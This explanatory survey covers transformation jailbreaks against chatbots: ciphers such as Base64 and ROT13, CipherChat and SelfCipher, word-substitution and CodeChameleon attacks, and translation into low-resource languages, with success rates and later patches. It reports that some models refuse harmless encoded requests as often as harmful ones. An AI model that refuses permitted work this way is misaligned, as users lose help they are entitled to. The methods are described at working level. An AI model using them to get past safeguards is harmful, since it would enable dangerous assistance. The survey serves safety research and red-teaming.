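# Cheap reusable input transformations as jailbreaks, and how they were patched

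## What a transformation jailbreak is and why it can work

Developers of AI chatbots train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks are long and carefully written, but a transformation jailbreak is simpler. The attacker applies a fixed rule to the request, such as encoding it with a cipher, translating it, or changing its tense. The model interprets the transformed request correctly and answers it, although it would have refused the original.

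People have been finding rules of this kind since at least 2023, when the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted that Morse code worked on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. These rules remain interesting because they bear on whether safety training teaches a model to avoid a harm or only to decline certain ways of asking for it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls the first "structural safety" and the second "behavioral safety", and treats past-tense, multilingual and encoded attacks as evidence that a model can have behavioral safety without structural safety.

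### The definition

An input transformation is a function f that turns any request r into another text, f(r), from which the model can still recover r. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) uses a stricter definition: f must always give the same output for the same input and must have an inverse, so that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s for any text s, apart from details such as capitalization. Ciphers meet this definition, as does Base64, a standard scheme for writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Changing a request to the past tense does not, because "How did people bake bread?" could have started as a question about the present or about the past, and no program can determine which. A model can usually guess the original well enough for the jailbreak to work.

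Here is one harmless question, "How do I bake bread?", in four forms.

| Transformation | What the model receives | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | Ipx ep J cblf csfbe? | Undo the shift |
| Translation | Sut ydw i'n pobi bara? | Read Welsh |
| Past tense | How did people bake bread? | Treat an account of the past as instructions for now |
| Masked word | How do I bake ____? (with a clue: a food made from flour, water and yeast) | Solve the clue and fill the gap |

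The letter shift is an encoding, which makes the text unreadable until it is decoded. The past tense is a rewording, which keeps the text readable but changes its grammar, style or stated purpose. Translation and masking fall between the two. Any current chatbot will answer all four versions because the bread request is harmless. A transformation becomes a jailbreak when it gets the model to answer a request that it refuses in plain form.

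Such a rule takes little effort to use because the attacker needs only the chat window. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) assumes an attacker who cannot see the model's internals or training data, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. That attacker can still adapt, trying new wordings in response to the model's replies. A transformation doesn't require this trial and error, and once somebody has published the rule, applying it takes no skill, because a few lines of code can shift the letters and a free website can do the translation.

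A transformation jailbreak is also reusable in two senses, which *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. The same rule works for many different requests without modification, and it often works on several models because they share the ability it relies on.

"No skill" needs a qualification, though, because a published jailbreak may have to be reworded to keep working, and that takes at least some competence. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the safety research group FAR.AI. They adapted most of the techniques and copied few, because they expected providers to patch exact prompts once these circulate widely.

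### Near cases

If f only has to be a function, nearly every jailbreak counts as a transformation jailbreak, since even pasting a paragraph in front of r is a function of r. *h4rm3l* (2024), a small programming language for assembling jailbreaks, represents role-play scripts and persuasive rephrasing as string transformations, alongside Base64 and translation. A more useful definition also requires the request itself to change form. Timm and colleagues sort their collection roughly this way: 17 of the 67 techniques are "transformations" that obscure the request, while others put it inside a fictitious document, surround it with a persona, or follow up on the model's first reply.

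By that standard, a role-play prompt is not a transformation jailbreak. It takes little effort and can be reused, but it tells the model to play a character with no scruples and leaves the request itself unaltered, in plain words. Rewordings that change the request's stated purpose are harder to classify, and no definition will place all of them cleanly. For example, if the bread question becomes a line in a story about a baker, the request has changed form, but the story has also given the model a reason to help.

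Optimised suffixes also don't count as cheap input transformations, because finding one takes a lot of computation and the request stays in plain view. These suffixes are strings, often gibberish, that an attacker appends to a plain request. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, describe the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A program uses the model's gradients, which show how each change of input would shift the output, to pick promising replacements for each piece of the suffix. It keeps the best one and repeats. The search requires a model whose internals the attacker can inspect, but the finished suffix can transfer to closed models, where it may be as easy to use as a cipher. Filters can easily detect gibberish suffixes because the text is statistically improbable.

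Persuasion over many turns adapts to the model's replies, so it is not a fixed rule. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) summarises one such attack, Crescendo, in which the attacker opens with innocuous topics and steers gradually towards the harmful one. Each message depends on the model's last reply, so no f written in advance could produce the conversation. An attack that uses several messages can still be a transformation if a set procedure produces them. Broomfield and colleagues split identical content into several turns this way, and found that the models' safety differed between the one-message and many-message versions. Timm and colleagues also count rewrites by a language model as static, so long as the rewriting model never sees the target's response.

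### The safeguards in the way

A transformed request to a commercial chatbot usually has to pass more than one safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline. An input classifier, which is a separate model, reads the request before or while the main model handles it, and an output classifier reads the answer. Someone who downloads and runs an open-weight model at home faces only the refusal training.

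An input classifier cannot recognize a harmful request if it cannot decode f(r). Wei and colleagues noted in 2023 that a filter built on a weaker model will not flag a Base64 request if it cannot read Base64, even though the stronger model behind it reads the request easily. The output classifier is harder to avoid because the answer normally comes back in plain English whatever the request looked like, so the attacker has to get the answer transformed as well. *LLM Censorship* (2023) proves that transforming the answer can always defeat a filter in principle. If the user has an inverse rule that the filter lacks, the filter cannot verify from the output alone whether the hidden content is permissible.

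That proof applies to a filter that checks only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could beat an earlier pair of separate classifiers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by scattering fragments of a request through harmless text or by having the model use innocent names for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that produced it. Hired attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries against the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old one. Two is a small number to base a rate on, but a lower rate is what one would expect, because the request often contains the information needed to decode the answer. A later version adds a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. This suits transformations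 well, since a model that answers an encoded request must represent the request's meaning internally.

These layers work much better at some companies than at others. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of their techniques, each with at most one transformation, against leading models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 1,000 combinations drawn at random, 63 were universal on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of $58 to find one, and 18 were universal on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278. Because these results are for combinations of techniques, they don't show how well any transformation works alone.

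### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The judge can be human or automated, and either kind can make mistakes. The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets per request before the attack counts as failed.

An attack's success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try had an independent 10% chance, twenty tries would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries on the same request are not independent, but extra tries still raise the success rate substantially. When Wei and colleagues tested 28 attacks on Claude v1.3, no single attack worked on more than 84% of the requests in their main test set, but at least one attack worked on every request.

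### Why the model answers

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for successful jailbreaks, and researchers still sort attacks by them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One of their attacks asked the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so a model that has written one tends to go on to answer the request. On GPT-4 this worked for 22% of 32 harmful requests, and for 6% when a plain greeting replaced the enthusiastic phrase.

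The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is the one that matters for transformations. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns from a huge and varied body of text and picks up Base64, Welsh and simple ciphers. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, nearly all of it in ordinary language. The model can therefore understand inputs that its safety training does not cover. Let C be the set of inputs that the model can understand and S the set on which it has learned to refuse harmful requests. A transformation works when f(r) is in C but not in S.

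If this account is right, a model too weak to decode f(r) should give confused replies. In the 2023 tests, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the Base64 attack were neither a clear refusal nor a relevant answer. GPT-4 could read Base64, and it gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32 requests. The account also implies that training on one kind of attack should enlarge S only around that kind of attack. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study, along with a harmless question in the same role-play format, but it still answered 38% of the harmful requests in Base64.

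Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because each new skill adds to C but nothing is automatically added to S. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. The 2026 results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit that advice better than they fit the idea that capable models must remain vulnerable to simple tricks.

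Most transformations belong under mismatched generalization because they add no competing goal. The letter-shifted bread question, for example, contains no persona, plea or instruction about how to begin the answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) puts ciphers, rare languages and ASCII art under mismatched generalization, and role-play and persuasion under competing objectives. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups misspellings, split words and rephrasing with ciphers.

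Jailbreaks don't always sort neatly into competing objectives and mismatched generalization. When GPT-4 received requests in Base64 but could answer normally, harmful answers fell from 11 of 32 to 3. Wei and colleagues inferred that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses. The enthusiastic opening exploits the same mechanism. Shida and colleagues attribute an attack built from an expert persona and other framing devices to mismatched generalization, but it looks at least as much like competing objectives.

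Rewordings are even harder to explain this way. A past-tense question is ordinary English, which safety training certainly covers, so it can lie outside S only in some subtler sense. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that refusal depended far more on a request's harm than on its vocabulary, at least for requests in plain language. Removing the trigger words from harmful requests left a Qwen model's refusal rate at 100% and lowered another model's only from 66% to 59%. This counts against the idea that models refuse because of alarming words and that a disguise works by hiding them. Outsiders also can't check directly what S contains for a commercial model, because the companies do not publish their safety training data.

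Some researchers therefore describe the failure without referring to training data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking a failure of invariance, because the response changes when a request's surface form changes but its intent does not. Broomfield and colleagues turn this into a standard, under which a model is safe across a transformation if a safe response to any request guarantees a safe response to the transformed version.

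A model can meet that standard by refusing everything in an unfamiliar format, and some models come close to doing so. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open-weight models harmful and harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then in look-alike characters with a note announcing the encoding. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With the encoding, it refused 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful encoded requests would have rated Llama slightly safer than Qwen, even though Llama's refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

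## Ciphers and standard encodings

Encodings are the simplest test of mismatched generalization. A few public formats make a request look like noise, but a capable model can decode it without a key.

### Formats a model already knows

The word "bread" looks like this in five of them.

| Encoding | Rule | "bread" |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Write the text as bits, cut them into groups of six, give each group one of 64 characters | YnJlYWQ= |
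| ROT13 | Move each letter 13 places along the alphabet | oernq |
| Atbash | Reverse the alphabet, so that A becomes Z | yivzw |
| Morse code | Replace each letter with dots and dashes | -... .-. . .- -.. |
| ASCII codes | Replace each character with its standard computer number | 98 114 101 97 100 |

Base64 lets software send files through channels built for text, and people on internet forums use ROT13 to hide spoilers. Unicode extends ASCII's numbering to other scripts, including Chinese. The Caesar cipher shifts letters as ROT13 does, but traditionally by three places.

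Models learn these formats from web text, which often shows an encoded example next to its solution. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding sentences at each of the 25 possible letter shifts, giving it the shift and one worked example. GPT-4 scored 82% at a shift of one, 76% at three, at least 50% at thirteen, and below 3% at every other shift. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the most common in a large sample of web text. Counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, so the difference in accuracy must come from the model's familiarity with the common shifts.

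GPT-4 was also partly guessing, since its accuracy on ROT13 fell from 51% to 13% when the hidden sentence was improbable. Reasoning step by step made it less dependent on familiar shifts, according to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). On seven-letter words, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, averaged 32% when it wrote out its reasoning, and scored nearly 100% in a version of the task that used numbers.

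### Base64 and ROT13 as jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues tested both encodings in 2023, and the results depended on how well the models could read them. On GPT-4, ROT13 produced harmful answers to 5 of the 32 requests, and Base64 to 11. Another 20 of the ROT13 replies were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer. Claude v1.3 had even more trouble with ROT13, giving 29 unclear replies and one harmful one. Base64 was more effective when combined with two attacks that exploit competing objectives, succeeding on 56% of the requests on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3.

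Wei and colleagues suspected that a later model would learn to follow ROT13, and one soon did. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. GPT-4o decoded all of the Base64 requests and 98% of the ROT13 requests, but the attacks succeeded only 10% and 24% of the time, respectively. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 86% of the Base64 requests and gave harmful answers to 46%.

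Handa and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that developers had added common encodings to their safety training. That is plausible, but the comparison with the 2023 results is loose because the two studies used different requests and judges. Wei and colleagues' attack also asked for the answer in Base64. Without that request, GPT-4's rate was only 9%. If this is the fairer comparison, GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 on Base64.

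### CipherChat

The best-known study of ciphers as jailbreaks is *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023). In its method, CipherChat, the attacker uses the system prompt to tell the model that it is an expert in the cipher and must converse in it, explain the cipher, and show a few encoded examples of an assistant giving harmful replies. The attacker then sends the encoded request and decodes the reply with a simple program. This requires control of the system prompt, which Wei and colleagues' attacker did not have.

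Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, on 199 queries in each of 11 domains, including crime, privacy, insults and mental health. They used GPT-4 to judge the replies, and in the crime domain its judgments matched those of human annotators 96.3% of the time on average. Averaged over the domains, the most effective English cipher, ASCII, led to unsafe replies 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on GPT-4. For the most effective Chinese cipher, Unicode, the rates were 17.4% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45.2% on GPT-4.

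GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could follow a conversation in cipher. In a sample of 50 crime queries per cipher, GPT-4 gave natural and relevant replies to 94% of queries in the Caesar cipher and 86% in Morse code, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave none in either. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not converse in Atbash at all, and GPT-4 usually failed to.

The averages are hard to interpret because many of the queries are ones a model would not refuse. One is whether using a phone for a long time harms your eyesight. GPT-4 answered it helpfully without CipherChat but contemptuously with it, and the judge could count the contemptuous reply as unsafe. Nearly all replies were unsafe in the insult and mental-health domains, where an unpleasant tone is enough for a reply to count as unsafe. The crime domain is closer to what people usually mean by a jailbreak. GPT-4's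 rates of unsafe replies there, in English, were 73.4% for Caesar, 68.3% for ASCII and 55.3% for Morse.

### SelfCipher

Yuan and colleagues also tested SelfCipher, a version that uses no cipher. It tells the model that it is an expert in an unnamed code and that the conversation will take place in that code. Everything after that, including the harmful examples and the request, is in ordinary language. SelfCipher is not an input transformation as defined here, because the request is unchanged.

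SelfCipher worked about as well as the real ciphers, and often better. Yuan and colleagues report that it beat them in almost all cases across the domains, but its results in the crime domain were mixed. On GPT-4, it reached 70.9% there in English, slightly below the Caesar cipher, and 53.3% in Chinese, above every real encoding.

SelfCipher worked partly because the model had nothing to decode, so nearly all of its replies were fluent and on topic. That can't be the whole reason, because plain English prompts with the same kind of harmful examples but no mention of ciphers produced unsafe replies only 1.0% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues kept the SelfCipher prompt but named the code "English", the rate also fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. On a single test question, a made-up name or "fake language" worked as well as "cipher", but the model refused when the code was called "human language".

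Yuan and colleagues suggest that the prompt activates a "secret cipher" inside the model. They also offer a more modest explanation, that safety training took place in natural language, so telling the model it is using something else weakens the training's effect. If so, the attack doesn't need unreadable text. Their tests on the crime domain, shown here for GPT-4 in English, separate the effects of the attack's components.

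| Version of the prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| Without the role instructions | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| Without examples | No usable replies | No usable replies | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| With harmless examples | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

SelfCipher's effect collapses if either the role or the harmful examples are removed. Morse and Caesar keep a good part of their effect with harmless examples, so the encoding itself contributed to it, but ASCII keeps almost none. CipherChat's well-known 72.1% result is a poor estimate of how ASCII itself affects a model's refusals, because it depended heavily on showing GPT-4 harmful replies to imitate.

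SelfCipher also did not transfer reliably to other models. In the crime domain, it got unsafe replies 70% of the time from Falcon-Chat 180B, 6% of the time from Claude 2, and never from the largest Llama 2 model. However, Yuan and colleagues accessed that Llama model through a demo that may have added its own safety prompt.

### Ciphers the model has not met

CipherChat relied on ciphers that GPT-4 could already use. Yuan and colleagues also tested ciphers they had invented, based on a random rearrangement of the alphabet and on substitutions of Chinese characters, but GPT-4 could not use them even when given more than ten examples. They concluded that letter-level ciphers absent from the pretraining data "cannot work". They already knew from an early version of Handa and colleagues' study that ciphers that substitute whole words were an exception.

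In that study's word-substitution cipher, the attacker swaps some words of the request for others and supplies the key. The attacker needs no knowledge of cryptography, and the four models that Handa and colleagues tested decoded between 82% and 98% of the requests. Attacks succeeded on 40% of the requests on GPT-4o, 66% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 54% on Llama 3.1 70B and 88% on Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker also added a "priming sentence" to each request to press for a detailed answer. Without the cipher, that sentence alone succeeded 48% of the time on the larger Llama and 66% on the smaller one, so the cipher added 6 percentage points on the first and 22 on the second. The sentence alone succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-4o and 8% on Gemini, so the cipher clearly mattered on those models.

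Handa and colleagues then added a second cipher on top of the word-substitution cipher, which made the attack more effective only on GPT-4o. The best combination raised GPT-4o's rate from 40% to 78%, and the model still decoded 92% of the requests. The other three models could decode almost nothing with two layers, and no combination exceeded 46% on any of them.

*CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made unfamiliar formats easier for models to read by including a decryption function in the prompt. The method uses a short custom program to scramble the order or structure of the words in a request, then presents the scrambled request and the matching function as a code completion task. The model works out the original request by reading the function, without running it.

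CodeChameleon succeeded 77.5% of the time on average across 820 harmful requests and seven models, according to a GPT-4 judge. Its success rate was 86.6% on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 57.6% for CipherChat. The gap was much wider on the largest Llama 2 model, at 74.5% against 8.6%, presumably because that model could not decode CipherChat's ciphers, while CodeChameleon's did not have to be learned in advance. Leaving out the decryption function cut the success rate on three Llama 2 models by between 30.5 and 47 percentage points. These models rarely recovered a request word for word, but they recovered its meaning at least 86% of the time, according to a GPT judge.

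CodeChameleon leaves words intact, so it does not quite test the claim about letters. Handa and colleagues came closer with a cipher that replaces each letter with its position in a grid. GPT-4o decoded 42% of the requests in this format and gave harmful answers to 36%, while the other models could barely decode it. Handa and colleagues call the cipher novel, but it closely resembles the Polybius square, a letter grid known since ancient Greece that may have appeared in GPT-4o's pretraining data.

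Attackers have since used randomly generated mappings successfully, and *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports jailbreaks through the ordinary interfaces of models as recent as GPT-5.5. The claim that such ciphers cannot work was fair for GPT-4 in 2023, but it did not hold for its successors.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) nonetheless concluded again, in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, that models decode only what occurs in pretraining data. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled Caesar, Atbash and Morse almost perfectly but failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare. However, they gave the model only one example of each cipher, and Bacon's cipher makes a text nearly eight times longer in tokens, the chunks in which a model reads, so length could explain the failure as easily as rarity.

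### Why encoded requests get through

There are three competing explanations for why encoded requests work as jailbreaks. The encoded text may lie outside the safety training data, decoding may use capacity that the model would otherwise use to judge the request, or the accompanying instructions and examples may cause most of the effect.

The best evidence for the gap in safety data comes from comparing formats that a model reads equally well. GPT-4o decoded 100% of the Base64 requests and 98% of the word-substitution ones, but the Base64 attacks succeeded 10% of the time and the word-substitution attacks 40%. Base64 had been a public jailbreak since 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to train against it and much less reason to anticipate a homemade word code. Lv and colleagues include a similar idea in their hypothesis that a model first checks a request's intent and then generates a response.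 When they forced Llama 2 models to begin their replies to unencrypted harmful requests positively, the models answered 88% to 99% of the requests. This fits the hypothesis, but it fits equally well with Wei and colleagues' simpler point that a model tends to continue as it has begun.

However, a model can sometimes read a cipher and still apply its safety training. Claude 2 gave relevant replies to 96% of CipherChat's ASCII queries about crime, and none of the replies was unsafe. Maskey and colleagues found a similar but partial effect when they asked models only to decode texts, not to act on them. Across four ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 71% of harmless texts but 46% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o showed a smaller drop, from 48% to 42%.

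Some of Claude's drop came from refusals, and some probably came from errors. With the Caesar cipher, a score for overlapping phrases fell as steeply as exact matches, as it would if Claude were refusing. With Atbash, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so Claude was mostly decoding the harmful text with small mistakes.

The case for decoding effort is weaker. It could explain why a second layer helped against GPT-4o, but a second layer also takes the request further from anything in the safety data. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that having a model decode first and reason afterwards can improve its answers to heavily encoded questions, but that concerns the quality of answers. CodeChameleon is evidence against this explanation, since supplying a decryption function should save effort, yet it made the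 attack stronger. SelfCipher also worked without requiring any decoding.

Role instructions and harmful examples clearly explain SelfCipher's success and much of CipherChat's, but not that of Wei and colleagues' Base64 attack, which used neither. Most likely, unfamiliar text weakens refusal by an amount that depends on the model and the format, and CipherChat's instructions and examples weakened it further, with an effect that would have been strong even without a cipher.

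### Newer models

Recent models often decode a hidden instruction and then decline to follow it. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) tested encoded instructions hidden in skill files, which tell an AI agent how to do a task. With two layers of encoding, GPT-6 Sol fully recovered 131 instructions and carried out 41. With a Caesar cipher alone, Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered 77 and carried out 2. These instructions came from a file rather than from the user, which gave the models another reason to refuse, so they may comply more often when a user asks directly.

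*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) retested the older ciphers on current models, using direct requests. It used *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 unsafe requests with 20 rewritten versions of each, some of them drawn from CipherChat. GPT-5.5 fulfilled an average of 4.7% of the requests across ASCII codes, Caesar, Atbash and Morse, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each fulfilled 0.8%. The same models fulfilled between 17% and 23% of the requests in plain English, as many of the benchmark's requests are borderline.

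Some of the figures that suggest a near-complete fix could be artifacts of the scoring. Latif and colleagues ran every reply through a decoder before judging it, so a harmful reply in plain English would come out as gibberish and count as safe. A reply from a model that had misread the request would also count as safe. Careful safety training is an unlikely explanation for the results of VibeThinker-1.5B, a small open-weight model that fulfilled 83% of the plain requests but only 6.9% of the encoded ones.

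## Translation into low-resource languages

Translation is a cleaner test than a cipher of whether safety training taught a model to refuse requests based on their meaning, because a translated request is ordinary prose with no role instructions, examples or key. A model that learned this should refuse a harmful request about as often in Zulu as in English, provided it understands Zulu. That understanding is hard to check, which makes several published results ambiguous.

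### Why there is a gap

Researchers class languages as high-, mid- or low-resource by how much text is available for training models. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) uses definitions from a survey of the world's languages by Joshi and colleagues. Low-resource languages have at most a small set of labelled examples, and some have almost no digital text at all. They make up about 94% of all languages and have around 1.2 billion speakers. Mid-resource languages, such as Ukrainian and Thai, have enough text on the web for pretraining. High-resource languages make up only about 1.5% of all languages but have 4.7 billion speakers. They have large amounts of text, and the best supplied also have plenty of labelled data.

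Researchers apply these labels inconsistently. Yong and colleagues classify Bengali as mid-resource and Arabic as high-resource, while *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) classifies them as low-resource and medium-resource, respectively. Comparing results for the same language is therefore safer than comparing results for groups with the same label.

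Models learn some Zulu or Hmong from the web, but developers have concentrated safety training on English, a gap known as mismatched generalization. Exploiting it once required someone who spoke the language. By 2023, Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and charged $0.02 per 1,000 characters, so anyone could translate a request into Zulu and the answer back into English for a few cents. People who use a chatbot in their own low-resource language also get weaker safeguards, even if they aren't trying to bypass them.

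### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators sorted the replies into bypasses, refusals, and unclear replies. A bypass had to encourage the harmful aim or offer at least one step towards it. Refusals included replies in which GPT-4 said it did not understand the language, and everything else was unclear. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out the unclear replies.

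| Language | Bypass | Refusal | Unclear | Refusals as a share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 99% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 93% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 86% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 51% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 24% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 53% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 14% |

Bengali had the highest bypass rate of the eight high- and mid-resource languages, at under 15%. An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages got at least one bypass on 79% of the requests, compared with 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones. The 79% figure assumes four attempts per request, and it is slightly below the 84% expected if each language's attempt succeeded independently at its individual rate.

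AIM, a role-play prompt popular at the time, succeeded on 56% of the same requests. Base64 succeeded on only one of the 520, far below its rate in Wei and colleagues' tests. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had already added protection against Base64. If so, that protection did not extend to requests translated into Zulu.

About two thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request into English instead of acting on it. In other unclear replies across the low-resource languages, it repeated phrases, only explained a sensitive word, or misread the request, for example by taking "script" to mean a play. Hmong's fairly low bypass rate is therefore a sign of weak comprehension rather than good safeguards. When GPT-4 replied clearly in Hmong, it refused only 14% of the time, less often than in Zulu. Excluding unclear replies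 is only a rough correction, because the requests GPT-4 understood may not be typical, and Google's translations may have caused some of the confusion.

The bypasses were also less detailed than the answers AIM produced in English. One step towards a harmful goal is a lenient standard for counting an answer as a bypass, and a later attempt to replicate the Scots Gaelic result raised doubts about how useful such answers are.

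### Plain translations and newer models

Atil and colleagues tested six newer models in ten languages. They used AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, a broader set, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Native speakers checked samples of GPT-4o's verdicts in every language except Swahili and agreed with them reasonably well. These are the shares of unsafe answers to the plain HarmBench requests.

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
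|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |

Plain translation into these languages had largely stopped working on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither model failed on more than 8% of requests in any of the ten. On AdvBench, GPT-4o failed on 0.8% of the Bengali requests, compared with 13% for GPT-4 in 2023. The open-weight models still had a large gap. The study did not include Zulu, Hmong, Guarani or Scots Gaelic, the languages in which GPT-4 did worst, so it can't show whether OpenAI had fixed them.

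The gap reappeared when Atil and colleagues added another jailbreak. They took a prompt that Andriushchenko and colleagues had optimised against GPT-4o, which combines rules against refusing with a suffix, and used it in all ten languages. On HarmBench, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers to it in English, where it usually detected and resisted the manipulation attempt. It gave unsafe answers 44% of the time in Turkish, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. GPT-4o's rate rose from 15% in English to 82% in Bengali. Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of text cannot explain these results. A likelier explanation is that developers had trained their models against manipulative prompts mostly in English.

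Another attack, which rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic and translates the names inside it, reversed the usual ranking of languages by safety. Across the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for formulas, while Telugu went from third least safe to safest. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting odd inputs in languages they know well. The comprehension condition applies here too, since a model has to understand the formula before it can answer it.

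Anthropic's published figures for its recent models don't cover low-resource languages, only higher-resource ones, where the problem is easier. GPT-4 was already refusing more than 90% of AdvBench requests in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi in 2023. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 succeeded in November, Anthropic reports tests on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without its additional production safeguards, the model avoided facilitating the harm in 94.7% of cases with no system prompt, and in 99.5% with the one that Anthropic uses on its consumer site. It refused 0% and 0.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, respectively, so it wasn't simply refusing everything in a foreign language. Anthropic pools the results across languages, which could hide a weakness in one of them.

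### Mixed languages and changed alphabets

An attacker does not have to translate a request completely, or write it in the usual alphabet. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, built a benchmark of 18 languages and four kinds of change from 385 AdvBench requests, each paired with a harmless request of similar structure. Besides standard translation, the changes are:

- Code-switching, which translates only the words that make the request harmful. For the bread question, with Welsh for the last two words, this would give "How do I pobi bara?"
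- Transliteration, which writes the translation in another script. The Russian for "How to bake bread?" becomes "Kak ispech khleb?"
- Repeated translation, from English into the other language, back into English, and out again, which makes the wording drift.

The tests covered three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. An attack counted as successful if a classifier did not label the reply a refusal. With standard translation, attacks on Llama succeeded on average about 8% of the time in the languages with the most data, compared with 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba.

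These figures overstate the danger. A filter removed gibberish and replies in the wrong language, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question still counted as a success. For Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili, Ifebi and colleagues report a success rate of 96%, while Atil and colleagues found unsafe answers to only 36% of the requests in the full AdvBench set. The translations and selection of requests may differ a little, but the scoring probably accounts for most of the gap.

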